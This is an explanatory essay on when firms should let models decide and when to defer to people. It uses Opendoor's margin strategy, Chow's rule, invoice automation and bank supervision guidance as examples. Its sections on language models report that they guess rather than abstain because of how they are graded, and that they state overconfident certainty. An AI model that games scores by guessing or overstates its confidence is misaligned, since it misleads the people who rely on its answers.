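Opendoor bought 1,169 homes in the third quarter of 2025, down from 3,504 a year earlier, according to its quarterly report to investors, *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025). The homes it owned were selling slowly, and 51% of those on the market had been there for more than 120 days.

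Kaz Nejatian, who became chief executive that September, blamed the wide margins, arguing on a November call with investors (AllMind, *OPEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call*) that they cause adverse selection. An owner with a good home has other options and rejects a low offer, while an owner whose home has a hidden problem may accept it. The trade publication RISMedia quotes him as calling it a bad strategy to slow purchases in order to buy at a large spread. The Real Deal's *Opendoor dismisses disappointing Q3, looks to new era* (2025) reported that he wanted to buy and sell many homes quickly and profit from "flow and tight spreads" instead of betting on the direction of the economy.

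A second invented example shows how this could happen. The firm's model cannot distinguish between the houses in a group, which have an average value of $310,000. Three quarters are worth $320,000, and the rest have hidden faults and are worth $280,000. Every owner knows which type she has and will accept $30,000 less than it is worth for a quick sale. Owners of good houses therefore accept $290,000 or more, and owners of faulty ones $250,000 or more.

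| Offer | Margin below the average value | Who sells | Average profit per house | Profit per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $10,000 | Everyone | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $290,000 | $20,000 | Everyone | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $285,000 | $25,000 | Owners of faulty houses | −$5,000 | −$125,000 |
| $270,000 | $40,000 | Owners of faulty houses | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| $250,000 | $60,000 | Owners of faulty houses | $30,000 | $750,000 |

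When the firm widens its margin from $20,000 to $25,000, it can no longer buy any good houses and starts to lose money on the ones it buys. With a very wide margin, it makes a large profit on each house but buys so few that it may not cover its fixed costs. This example overstates the effect, since real owners of good houses don't all start refusing offers at the same price. In the earlier example, where quality varied smoothly, a wider margin always raised the profit per house, though by less than the firm might expect. Nejatian's argument can therefore hold in some cases but not in all, and whether it held for Opendoor depends on who was turning down its offers.

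### Opendoor's year of narrow margins

Nejatian changed several things at once. According to AllMind's *Q3 2025 Opendoor Technologies Inc Earnings Call*, the company planned to make stronger offers for good homes likely to sell quickly, be disciplined on riskier ones, and do standard inspections before making an offer. Inman's *New Opendoor CEO's plan* (2025) reported that the company was buying 230 homes a week by the last week of October 2025, about twice as many as when he arrived.

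The figures in the table come from Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026), except for the last row. That row comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026), which summarizes the company's filing of November 5, 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the homes, including write-downs.

| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Gross margin | Share of listed homes on the market for over 120 days |
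|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 1,757 | 4,299 | 8.2% | 36% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 7.2% | 51% |
| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 7.7% | 33% |
| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 10.0% | 10% |
| Q2 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 9.7% | 9% |
| Q3 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | 3.7% | 18% |

Until the summer of 2026, the results supported Nejatian. Opendoor made more on each sale despite buying at narrower margins, as would be expected if it were getting better homes. Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* reported that homes bought in October 2025 were selling more than twice as fast as those bought a year earlier, and that the company expected them to earn the best margins of any October purchases in its history.

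However, selection also affects these figures. Only a little over half of the October homes had found a buyer when Opendoor described them, and the best homes in any group tend to sell first. The share of old listings also falls when a firm buys quickly, because its newest homes haven't been listed for long. The first very large group of purchases was the 4,378 homes bought in the second quarter of 2026, which began to reach 120 days on the market in the third quarter.

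In the third quarter, Opendoor bought over four times as many homes as a year earlier but sold only 6% more, and it ended September with about 7,600 homes worth $2.57 billion. It wrote down their value by $53 million and lost $218 million in total, including a $96 million charge for staff shares. In August it had predicted that revenue would rise by at least 20% year on year, but revenue rose by 11.7%. It had also told investors that it could become profitable without a recovery in the housing market, but it then admitted that it was behind on its profit goal, citing a slower market.

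The market did get worse. Brian Bair, the chief executive of Opendoor's smaller rival Offerpad, said mortgage rates rose from about 6.7% in early August to about 7.4% in early October (Johansen, 2026, *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). That increase adds about 7% to monthly payments on a new 30-year loan. Opendoor's margins also usually drop between the second and third quarters. A wide margin would have cushioned some of the fall in prices. However, a slow market isn't evidence that the sellers who came to Opendoor had worse homes than before.

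Offerpad, by contrast, widened its margins when rates rose and backed out of contracts on homes that no longer met its requirements. Its revenue also missed its forecast, at $78 million instead of $90 million to $100 million, which suggests that the market hurt both companies. But its write-downs were minimal, and aged homes made up only 2.6% of its inventory. This is weak evidence in favor of wider margins, because Offerpad had bought 605 homes that quarter and held only 684 at the end of it, so most were too new to have aged. It also buys only newer homes that need little work.

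Opendoor's write-down comes to about $7,000 for each home it held, compared with Zillow's $31,000. Without the write-down, its gross margin would have been close to 9%, a little below the previous quarter's, so the homes it sold were still fairly profitable. The main uncertainty is how much the unsold homes will sell for. Opendoor expects an operating loss of $70 million to $85 million (before interest, taxes and several other items) in the fourth quarter as it sells them.

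We can't credit narrow margins alone for Opendoor's good results in early 2026. Inspections let the firm learn some of what only the seller knew. Opendoor was also expanding a contract, now called Cash Now, More Later, that pays the seller part of the price upfront and more after the resale. It made up 35% of weekly volume by the end of 2025. An owner who knows her house is better than the model's estimate has good reason to choose this contract, because she shares in the higher resale price. The contract could therefore bring in better homes at any margin and leave Opendoor with less money at risk.

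### Setting the margin

A firm that treats its margin as a simple cushion will calculate its profit as the margin minus its costs. But the margin also affects who accepts. If the firm offers b for a house, its expected profit before costs is

P(seller accepts b) · (E[value | seller accepts b] − b)

Lowering b widens the gap between the estimate and the offer, but it also lowers the chance of acceptance and usually the expected value of the houses that owners still agree to sell. The firm can't get either figure from its model's average error over all homes, because that average includes homes whose owners would have refused.

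The firm can measure both by varying its margin at random among similar houses in the same weeks, then comparing how many owners accept at each margin and how far resale prices fall short of the estimates. Because all the houses face the same mortgage rates, the firm won't mistake a change in the market for a change in the sellers. The comparison isn't reliable until nearly all the houses have sold, including the slow ones.

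## When should a model leave the decision to someone else?

A firm that doubts its estimate for a particular house can lower its offer, or it can have the model abstain and send someone to look at the house first. Abstaining can also mean taking the fallback action, as iBuyers in effect did with the hardest-to-price homes.

Most models cannot leave a decision to someone else. *Uncertainty* (Weytjens, 2025), a textbook chapter for business students, describes a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs. Given a photograph of a camel, the model will confidently label it a cat or a dog.

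### Chow's rule

In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a model should abstain. The rule has the same form as the cost-loss threshold, with abstention as the protection. If a wrong decision costs E, passing the case on costs A, and the model's decision has a probability e of being wrong, the model should decide when

e · E < A, which means e < A/E

The total cost of many cases is the sum of their individual costs, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost in each case gives the lowest expected total.

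If an error costs 50 and a review costs 4, the firm should automate every case in which the model's error probability is below 8%. This limit holds only if reviewers are always right. If they err 3% of the time, the expected cost of a review is 4 + 0.03 × 50 = 5.5, and the limit rises to 11%.

When the two kinds of error have different costs, there are two limits. The firm gains 10 on a good purchase and loses 30 on a bad one. If q is the chance that a house is a good purchase, and an inspection would show for certain whether it is, then on average buying at once earns 40q − 30, declining earns 0, and inspecting first earns 10q minus the inspection fee.

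| Inspection fee | Decline at once | Inspect first | Buy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q below 10% | 10% to 97% | above 97% |
| 3 | q below 30% | 30% to 90% | above 90% |
| 6 | q below 60% | 60% to 80% | above 80% |
| 7.5 or more | q below 75% | never | above 75% |

The inspections cluster around the 75% threshold, where the choice would otherwise be hardest. A house with a 50% chance has the most uncertain outcome, but at a fee of 6 the firm should decline it without inspecting it.

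### How many cases should the model decide?

Selective prediction means letting a model decide some cases and pass the rest to someone else. The share it decides is its coverage. A firm can see the trade-off between coverage and errors by ranking cases from the highest to the lowest model confidence and plotting the error rate among the decided cases as coverage grows. Suppose a model faces 1,000 cases. Its error probability is 1% on 400 of them, 5% on 300, 10% on 200 and 40% on the last 100. An error costs 50 and a review costs 4, as before.

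| Cases the model decides | Error rate among them | Total cost if reviewers never err | Total cost if reviewers err 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 400 | 1.0% | 2,600 | 3,500 |
| 700 | 2.7% | 2,150 | 2,600 |
| 900 | 4.3% | 2,350 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 3,950 | 3,950 |

The model should decide 700 cases if reviewers never make mistakes. If they err 3% of the time, the limit on the model's error risk rises to 11%, so it should also decide the 200 cases with a 10% risk.

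The model's error rate over all 1,000 cases is 7.9%, just under the 8% limit. A firm that compared this average with the limit would automate every case and pay 3,950, almost as much as reviewing every case would cost. Chow's rule has to be applied case by case, because half of the errors occur in the 100 worst cases.

The rule also fails if the firm applies it to a poorly calibrated score. Suppose an overconfident model reports only an eighth of each true error probability. Even the worst cases then have a stated error probability of 5%, so the firm automates every case. The model still ranks the cases perfectly, so the firm can repair the score if it has enough past cases with known answers. It can recalibrate the score or read the best cutoff from the curve of error against coverage, which depends only on the ranking. If the score ranks cases no better than chance, no cutoff will help,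 because the error rate will be about 7.9% at every cutoff.

### Would the person do better?

Chow's rule in its simple form treats all reviews alike, but people are also better at some cases than others. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed a method in 2018 that they called learning to defer, in which a system learns to estimate whether the person would do better on the case at hand. With the same costs, it should hand over a case when

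50 · (model's error probability − person's error probability) > 4

The person's error probability must therefore be more than 8 percentage points lower than the model's. In this invented example, a fixed limit of 11% gets both cases wrong:

| Case | Model's error probability | Reviewer's error probability | Cost if the model decides | Cost if the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | 20% | 15% | 10 | 11.5 |
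| Easy for the reviewer | 10% | 1% | 5 | 4.5 |

People and current AI models find different things difficult. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote simple questions that at least one of several AI models had answered wrongly, and gave them to people and to 18 recent models. Across 19 types of question, the types that people found harder tended to be easier for the models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The people and the models answered different selections of questions, so only the order of the types is comparable.

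A person may make more mistakes than a model. On the questions Kelly and colleagues kept for the final exam, people working without tools were right 91% of the time, while the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The comparison is rough because the researchers wrote every question to make models fail and kept only those that at least three out of four people had solved.

To train a system to defer, the firm needs to know how well its reviewers would decide all kinds of cases. If reviewers see only the cases the model passes on, the firm has no record of how they handle the others. It can get one by sending them a small random sample of the cases the model would normally decide. It should repeat this when staff change, or when reviewers start to see the model's answers, which may affect their own.

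Limited reviewer time changes the rule again. If reviewers can handle only 100 of the 1,000 cases in the example, they should take the 100 with a 40% error risk. The model then has to decide the 200 with a 10% risk, even though they are above the 8% limit. If reviewers make no mistakes, one more review would save an expected error cost of 5, so the firm should pay up to 5 for it, compared with the usual 4.

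When reviews take different amounts of time, the firm should rank cases by saving per minute. A 5-minute review that saves 6 should come before a 20-minute review that saves 10. Ranking by the model's uncertainty alone can fill the reviewers' day with cases they can't solve either.

### Does the most accurate model make the best decisions?

Choosing a model by its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is common among firms but can be a mistake if the model is allowed to abstain. Suppose a correct decision gains 1, a wrong one loses 9 and abstention is worth 0. One model is right in 88% of cases but equally confident in all of them, so the firm can only let it decide every case or none. If the model decides every case, the firm earns 0.88 − 9 × 0.12 = −0.20 per case. A second model is right in only 80% of cases, but it is confident in 60% of all cases and right in 99% of those. If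 it decides only those, the firm earns 0.594 − 9 × 0.006 = 0.54 per case.

Sayin, Yang and colleagues, in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, point out that choosing a model by accuracy assumes that errors are no worse than abstentions. In their experiments, standard measures could favor models that would leave a firm worse off than sending every case to a person. Measures that weight some errors more heavily than others also failed, because they leave out abstention. Some complex, poorly calibrated models did worse than simple methods that are decades old. The standard measures became even less reliable when new cases differed from the training data.

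The ranking of today's leading language models also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge launched in October 2026, reports both accuracy and a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, with 68% right, but its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers are wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Its other published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and mostly declines to answer the rest. The table uses these figures to calculate each model's score under other penalties.

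| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 68 | 59 |
| 1 (net score) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |
| 9 | about −130 | about 17 |

Gemini is the better choice for any firm whose loss from a wrong answer is more than about half its gain from a right one. Either model might abstain more often if its instructions stated a high penalty for wrong answers, so a firm should test both with its own costs in the instructions.

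### Why do language models guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess when unsure partly because of how developers grade them. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper used this kind of scoring. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

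Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. This is Chow's rule expressed as a score. For the firm with an error limit of 8%, t is 92% and the penalty is 11.5. In money terms, a correct automatic decision saves the 4 that a review would have cost, and a wrong one costs 46 more than a review, which is 11.5 times as much.

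The same team tested the remedy in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and tried a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With ordinary instructions, this method lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty.

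The experiment shows that grading affects which methods look worthwhile, but not how much of the guessing in existing models comes from grading. Stating the rule also didn't solve the problem by itself. The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they would all have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller models may barely respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with this instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when Moon told them how likely a given answer was to be right. So a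 firm shouldn't assume that a model that often abstains is applying the stated threshold.

The firm can apply the threshold itself: it gets a confidence score from the model, recalibrates the score and discards answers that fall below the threshold. In Moon's tests, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50% when the recalibration used the same questions as the test. It did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75% when the recalibration and the test used different sets of quiz questions. The past cases a firm uses to set its threshold should therefore closely resemble the ones it will automate.

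### How good is a model's stated confidence?

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and then to attempt them (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). Its estimated chance of success averaged 62% over the 87 problems that qualified, but it solved nine (10%). Part of the gap is probably the optimizer's curse, since listing only problems with high estimates favors overestimates.

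The ranking was still useful. A solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one 71% of the time, where random scores would manage 50%. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly start with the highest-rated problems but shouldn't expect to solve three quarters of them. (With only nine successes, the figure of 71% is itself uncertain.)

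*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) also found overconfidence when it tested GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on legal questions. When none of the options was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Discarding answers below 90% confidence removed many of the errors, but the paper notes that a firm can find such a cutoff only by using cases with known answers. Two specialized decision models were much better calibrated on the same questions.

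In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. None of the models tested declined to answer, though the test didn't score abstention. When confidence scores hardly vary, they give a firm little help in choosing which decisions to leave to someone else. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined the worst case, a small model that runs on users' own devices. Its stated confidence averaged about 99% and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, scoring 47% on a measure where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra scored 71%.

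These studies used different models and tasks, so they don't give a general rate of overconfidence. Together they suggest that a firm should plot error against coverage on its own cases before using a model's stated confidence in Chow's rule.

### Is one test per case enough?

A model may also answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. To measure this, Kelly and colleagues built their exam from 136 groups of four closely related questions, which differed in details such as names or the layout of a picture. They asked each model every question six times and estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row.

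The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on the stricter measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The actual figures are higher because each model's errors cluster on certain questions.

If a firm runs each case once, the single-try figure still gives the expected number of errors. On 1,000 questions like these, the five best models would make about 20 to 45 errors each. The stricter figure matters when the firm uses a test to decide which kinds of case to automate. A kind of case with a 20% error rate will pass a single test 80% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 8% limit, the firm needs about 36 independent tests without an error.

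The tests should also cover variations of the case. In most groups of four related questions where the 12 best models made any errors, the errors were all on one question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions together had 11 wrong answers in 324 tries. A firm that had tested only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task. Error rates on ordinary business cases may be lower, since the researchers selected questions that models had already answered incorrectly.

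Running a case several times and abstaining when the answers disagree will catch some errors, but this works less well for the best models. In four tries at a question, GPT-6 Luna has about a 24% chance of giving a mixture of right and wrong answers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is only about 0.4%, because when it gets a question wrong once, it almost always gets it wrong every time. Repetition would reveal these errors only if the wrong answers differed from each other. A second model may not catch them either, since models from different companies often failed the same question. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which people read relatively well, so a firm with limited reviewer time might start by having people check the cases that depend on an image.

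## How should a firm decide where to use a model?

A model whose errors cluster in certain kinds of case can be worth using on the others. A firm therefore has to decide which cases to give it, and can do so in six steps:

1. Name the action and the fallback. "Using AI for invoices" is too vague to test. "Paying an invoice without a clerk's review" is an action, and its fallback is to pay after a review.
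2. Put a price on each kind of error and on the fallback.
3. Test the model on cases newer than its training data, and count the errors separately for each kind of case.
4. For each kind of case, compare the model's expected cost with the fallback's.
5. Start with a small share of the cases in which the model is cheaper.
6. Decide before starting what result would end the trial.

The firm should finish the first two steps before it sees any test results. Otherwise, a manager who wants to use the model can easily choose an error cost that justifies it.

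### Ten thousand invoices

Suppose a firm pays 10,000 invoices a month, and a model can read each one and fill in the payee, amount and account. A wrong payment costs 200 on average, a review costs 5, and reviewers never make mistakes. By Chow's rule, the firm should pay an invoice without review if the model's chance of error on it is below 5/200, or 2.5%.

| Type of invoice | Number | Model's error rate | Cost if automated | Cost if reviewed |
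|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular supplier, usual format | 6,000 | 1% | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| Regular supplier, unusual format | 3,000 | 3% | 18,000 | 15,000 |
| New supplier | 1,000 | 12% | 24,000 | 5,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 2.7% | 54,000 | 50,000 |

If the firm automates only the invoices in the first row, it pays 12,000 for errors and 20,000 to review the other 4,000 invoices. The total of 32,000 is 18,000 less than it would pay without the model. A firm that looked only at the bottom row would miss this saving and reject the model, because automating everything costs more than reviewing everything.

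The case against automating new suppliers' invoices is strong, because the model would have to make about a fifth as many errors to be worth using. The case against automating the unusual formats is weak and assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they get 1% of these invoices wrong, each review costs 5 + 0.01 × 200 = 7 on average, and reviewing all 3,000 costs 21,000, which makes automation cheaper. The firm should therefore measure its reviewers' errors too, for example by having a second clerk recheck a random sample.

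The firm also needs to check its estimate of the average cost of an error, because a rare, large loss can raise it sharply. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost 200 each, and one sends 20,000 to a fraudster. The average cost is then 398, and the break-even error rate falls to 1.3%. Automating the first group still pays, but it saves about 6,000 a month instead of 18,000. A test that finds only a few errors will probably miss such a loss, so the firm has to estimate the cost of these losses from other evidence, such as past fraud. It could also have a person check every payment above 5,000, which would take little time if most invoices are small.

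### Testing on newer cases

The simplest way to test a model is to hold back a random tenth of the data, train on the rest and count the errors on the held-back part. This test can make the model look more accurate than it will be in use. If 50 suppliers switch to a new invoice format in January, a random sample of last year's invoices won't include it, so the firm would have to test the model on January's invoices to see how it handles the change.

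Using a model in a new place can cause the same problems as using it in a later year. In *AI for Business*, Verbeke, Baesens and colleagues (2025) warn against using a model in France if it was trained on data from Germany. They also cite a 2021 review of models for detecting COVID-19 in chest images. The review started from 2,212 studies and found no model fit for clinical use. The reviewers recommended, among other things, stating how uncertain each prediction was, because many of the models had been trained on small data sets.

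The firm must be able to tell which group an invoice belongs to before the model processes it, so it can group invoices by supplier, format or amount. It also shouldn't choose groups by searching the test results for low error rates, because that brings back the optimizer's curse. Suppose it divides its invoices into 20 groups that all have a true error rate of 3%, and tests 100 invoices from each. On average, about four groups will show an error rate of 1% or less by luck, and the firm will automate them by mistake. It can avoid this by choosing the groups on one set of test cases and measuring their error rates on another.

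### How much can 300 test cases show?

Suppose the firm tests the model on 300 recent invoices from regular suppliers in the usual format and finds 3 errors. The measured error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. A standard 95% interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a test result. The table shows this interval for tests of different sizes.

| Test cases | Errors | 95% interval for the true error rate |
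|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |

With 300 cases, the interval includes error rates above the 2.5% break-even point, so the test doesn't establish that automation is cheaper. The firm would need about 500 cases with the same share of errors to rule out a loss at this level of confidence.

But a risk-neutral firm doesn't need to rule out a loss. If the true error rate is 1%, automating the 6,000 invoices saves 18,000 a month, and if it is 2.9%, the firm loses about 4,800. Suppose the firm considered every error rate equally likely before the test. After the test, the expected rate is 4/302, or 1.3%, and there is only about a 6% chance that the true rate is above 2.5%. Automating would save about 14,000 a month on average, and a firm that waited for proof of a low error rate would forgo those savings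 in the meantime.

A better reason for caution is that the interval accounts only for chance in the sampling. It is valid only if the 300 invoices are independent of one another and resemble future ones. If they came from ten suppliers, and the model tends to get each supplier's invoices all right or all wrong, the test is closer to 10 cases than to 300. Daily use may also raise problems that no test on old invoices would reveal.

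Starting small limits the damage from such surprises. If an unforeseen fault pushes the error rate to 20%, a month's errors cost 40,000 if the firm has automated 1,000 invoices and 240,000 if it has automated all 6,000. Zillow did the opposite when it expanded its home-buying in 2021. The firm should pick the 1,000 invoices at random from the group. If it picks the easiest ones, or those from an enthusiastic department, it will learn little about the other 5,000.

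### Setting a stopping rule

When clerks stop reviewing invoices, the firm stops seeing most of the model's errors. Suppliers will complain if they are underpaid but may not if they are overpaid. The firm therefore needs to keep checking a random sample of the automated invoices. Suppose it automates the whole group, has clerks check 300 invoices a month, and returns to full review if they find 8 or more errors. Eight errors in 300 is just above the break-even rate.

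| True error rate | Chance of stopping in any one month |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1% |
| 2.5% | about 48% |
| 3% | about 68% |
| 4% | about 91% |

The rule rarely stops a good model and quickly catches one that has become much worse. It takes longer to catch one that is only slightly too inaccurate, but such a model does little harm. At an error rate of 3%, automating the 6,000 invoices costs 6,000 a month more than reviewing them. The checks cost 1,500 a month, and the firm recovers about 600 of this if the clerks catch three errors in time to prevent the loss.

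Without a rule set in advance, managers can explain away each bad month as a fluke, especially if they championed the model. But checking the results every day and stopping after the first bad day would end many good trials. The firm also has to keep the fallback available. If it has dismissed the clerks who used to review these 6,000 invoices, it can't go back to full review when the rule requires it.

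### When there is no right answer to check

A clerk can usually tell whether the firm paid an invoice correctly, but some decisions can't be checked this way. If a shop sends a customer a catalog and she spends $50, nobody can observe what she would have spent without it, so the shop can't count its model's errors. It can still estimate how much each mailing policy would earn and how uncertain that estimate is.

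Max Farrell, Tengyuan Liang and Sanjog Misra developed a way to do this with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Chicago Booth's *How (In)accurate Is Machine Learning?* describes their test on data from about 300,000 customers of a large American consumer products company, two thirds of whom had received a catalog. Within three months, 6% of the customers bought something, spending an average of $118 per buyer, or about $7 per customer overall. The researchers applied eight deep-learning models and calculated how much uncertainty remained in the mailing decision with each one.

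The method has four steps:

1. A network predicts how much each customer would spend with a catalog and without one, based on what the company knows about her.
2. The company corrects the predictions using what customers actually spent. For a customer who received a catalog, the corrected figure for spending with one is: prediction + (actual spending − prediction) / (chance that a customer like her received one). For a customer who didn't receive one, the figure is just the prediction. The figures for spending without a catalog work the same way in reverse.
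3. To evaluate a mailing policy, the company takes each customer's corrected figure for the action the policy would choose, subtracts the costs and averages the results.
4. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of the number of customers.

To see how the correction works, suppose the network predicts that every customer would spend $8 with a catalog, but the true average is $7. Two thirds of the customers received a catalog, and their corrected figures average 8 + (7 − 8)/(2/3) = $6.50. The others keep their prediction of $8. The average over all customers is then $7, which is correct even though the network predicted $8 for everyone.

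The error bars are valid only if the deep network's predictions are close enough to the best possible ones. Farrell, Liang and Misra therefore derived bounds on how large this gap is likely to be for a given amount of data. With enough data, the network's prediction errors add little to the uncertainty about a policy's average profit.

Suppose a new policy seems to earn $0.50 more per customer than mailing everyone, and that the difference between the two policies has a standard deviation of $60 across customers. With 300,000 customers, the 95% interval for the gain runs from $0.29 to $0.71, so the company can be fairly sure that the new policy is better. With 3,000 customers, the interval runs from a loss of $1.65 to a gain of $2.65. The new policy is still the better choice if switching is free, but the company has good reason to run a larger trial before spending much on the switch.

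These intervals apply to the average result for customers like those in the experiment. They don't cover one customer's behavior or spending in a recession. If the company designed the new policy by searching the same data for the most profitable customers, it should estimate the gain on customers it left out of the search.

### What do American bank supervisors expect?

Banks use models to approve loans, detect fraud and measure risk, and supervisors have long examined how banks manage these models. From 2011, the main American guidance was a letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

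The new guidance isn't enforceable. The regulators say they won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI, such as chatbots, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own.

Its advice is close to the later steps of the procedure for invoices:

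- Developers test a model on cases it hasn't seen, including cases from a later period.
- The bank normally validates the model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, the bank can limit the model's use or watch it more closely.
- The bank compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. If the errors persistently exceed thresholds the bank has set, it considers adjusting or rebuilding the model.
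- Experts who are independent enough to be objective, and influential enough to force changes, challenge the model throughout its life.
- A bank that buys a model from a vendor still checks how well it performs, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

The regulators also distinguish a model's risk from its accuracy, and say that an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it. The risk depends partly on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for, so the same model can be riskier at one bank than at another. A bank should also consider its models together, since several that share the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

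The guidance reasonably sets no maximum error rate, since the right maximum depends on the costs. Its sections on testing and validation mention benchmarking a model against other models, but not against what the bank would do without one. A bank could therefore follow the guidance carefully and still reject a model with a 3% error rate in favor of staff who make mistakes 5% of the time.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and helped to write the April guidance, has since addressed the kinds of AI that the guidance leaves out. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), from November 4, introduces a framework for its examiners; "super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI in general. The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, while the sophistication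 of the technology matters less. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the OCC's framework doesn't create requirements for banks either. The framework distinguishes between a person who approves each action in advance and one who watches the system and can step in. The choice may depend on how serious and reversible the consequences are and on how many cases the system handles. The framework also suggests monitoring rare events that could do serious harm, as well as average performance, and testing fallback processes for the most important uses. In the invoice example, the firm would need to watch for the 20,000 payment to a fraudster and make sure its clerks could take the work back.

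More rules or advice may follow. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), its notice to banks about the April guidance, said the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in June that examiners had begun to raise the subject in routine examinations. The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

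### Do people weigh errors sensibly?

Even a well-chosen policy will fail if staff override the model in the wrong cases. Experiments suggest that many people care more about a forecast's chance of being almost exactly right than about how far off it is on average.

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) report nine studies with a total of 4,820 participants. They found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. To most people, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 seems larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12. This favors erratic forecasters. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 4, while a manager is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The algorithm has the lower average error, 4 compared with 5. But if people's dissatisfaction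 grows with the square root of the error, they will prefer the manager, whose forecasts cause an average dissatisfaction of about 1.6 (0.5 × √10), compared with 2 (√4) for the algorithm.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes some of the experiments. In one, participants could pay to upgrade their forecasting model, and they would pay more for a model with a higher chance of a perfect forecast than for others with the same average performance and expected earnings. In another, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. They chose their own more often in less predictable tasks, even when they recognized that the algorithm was better on average.

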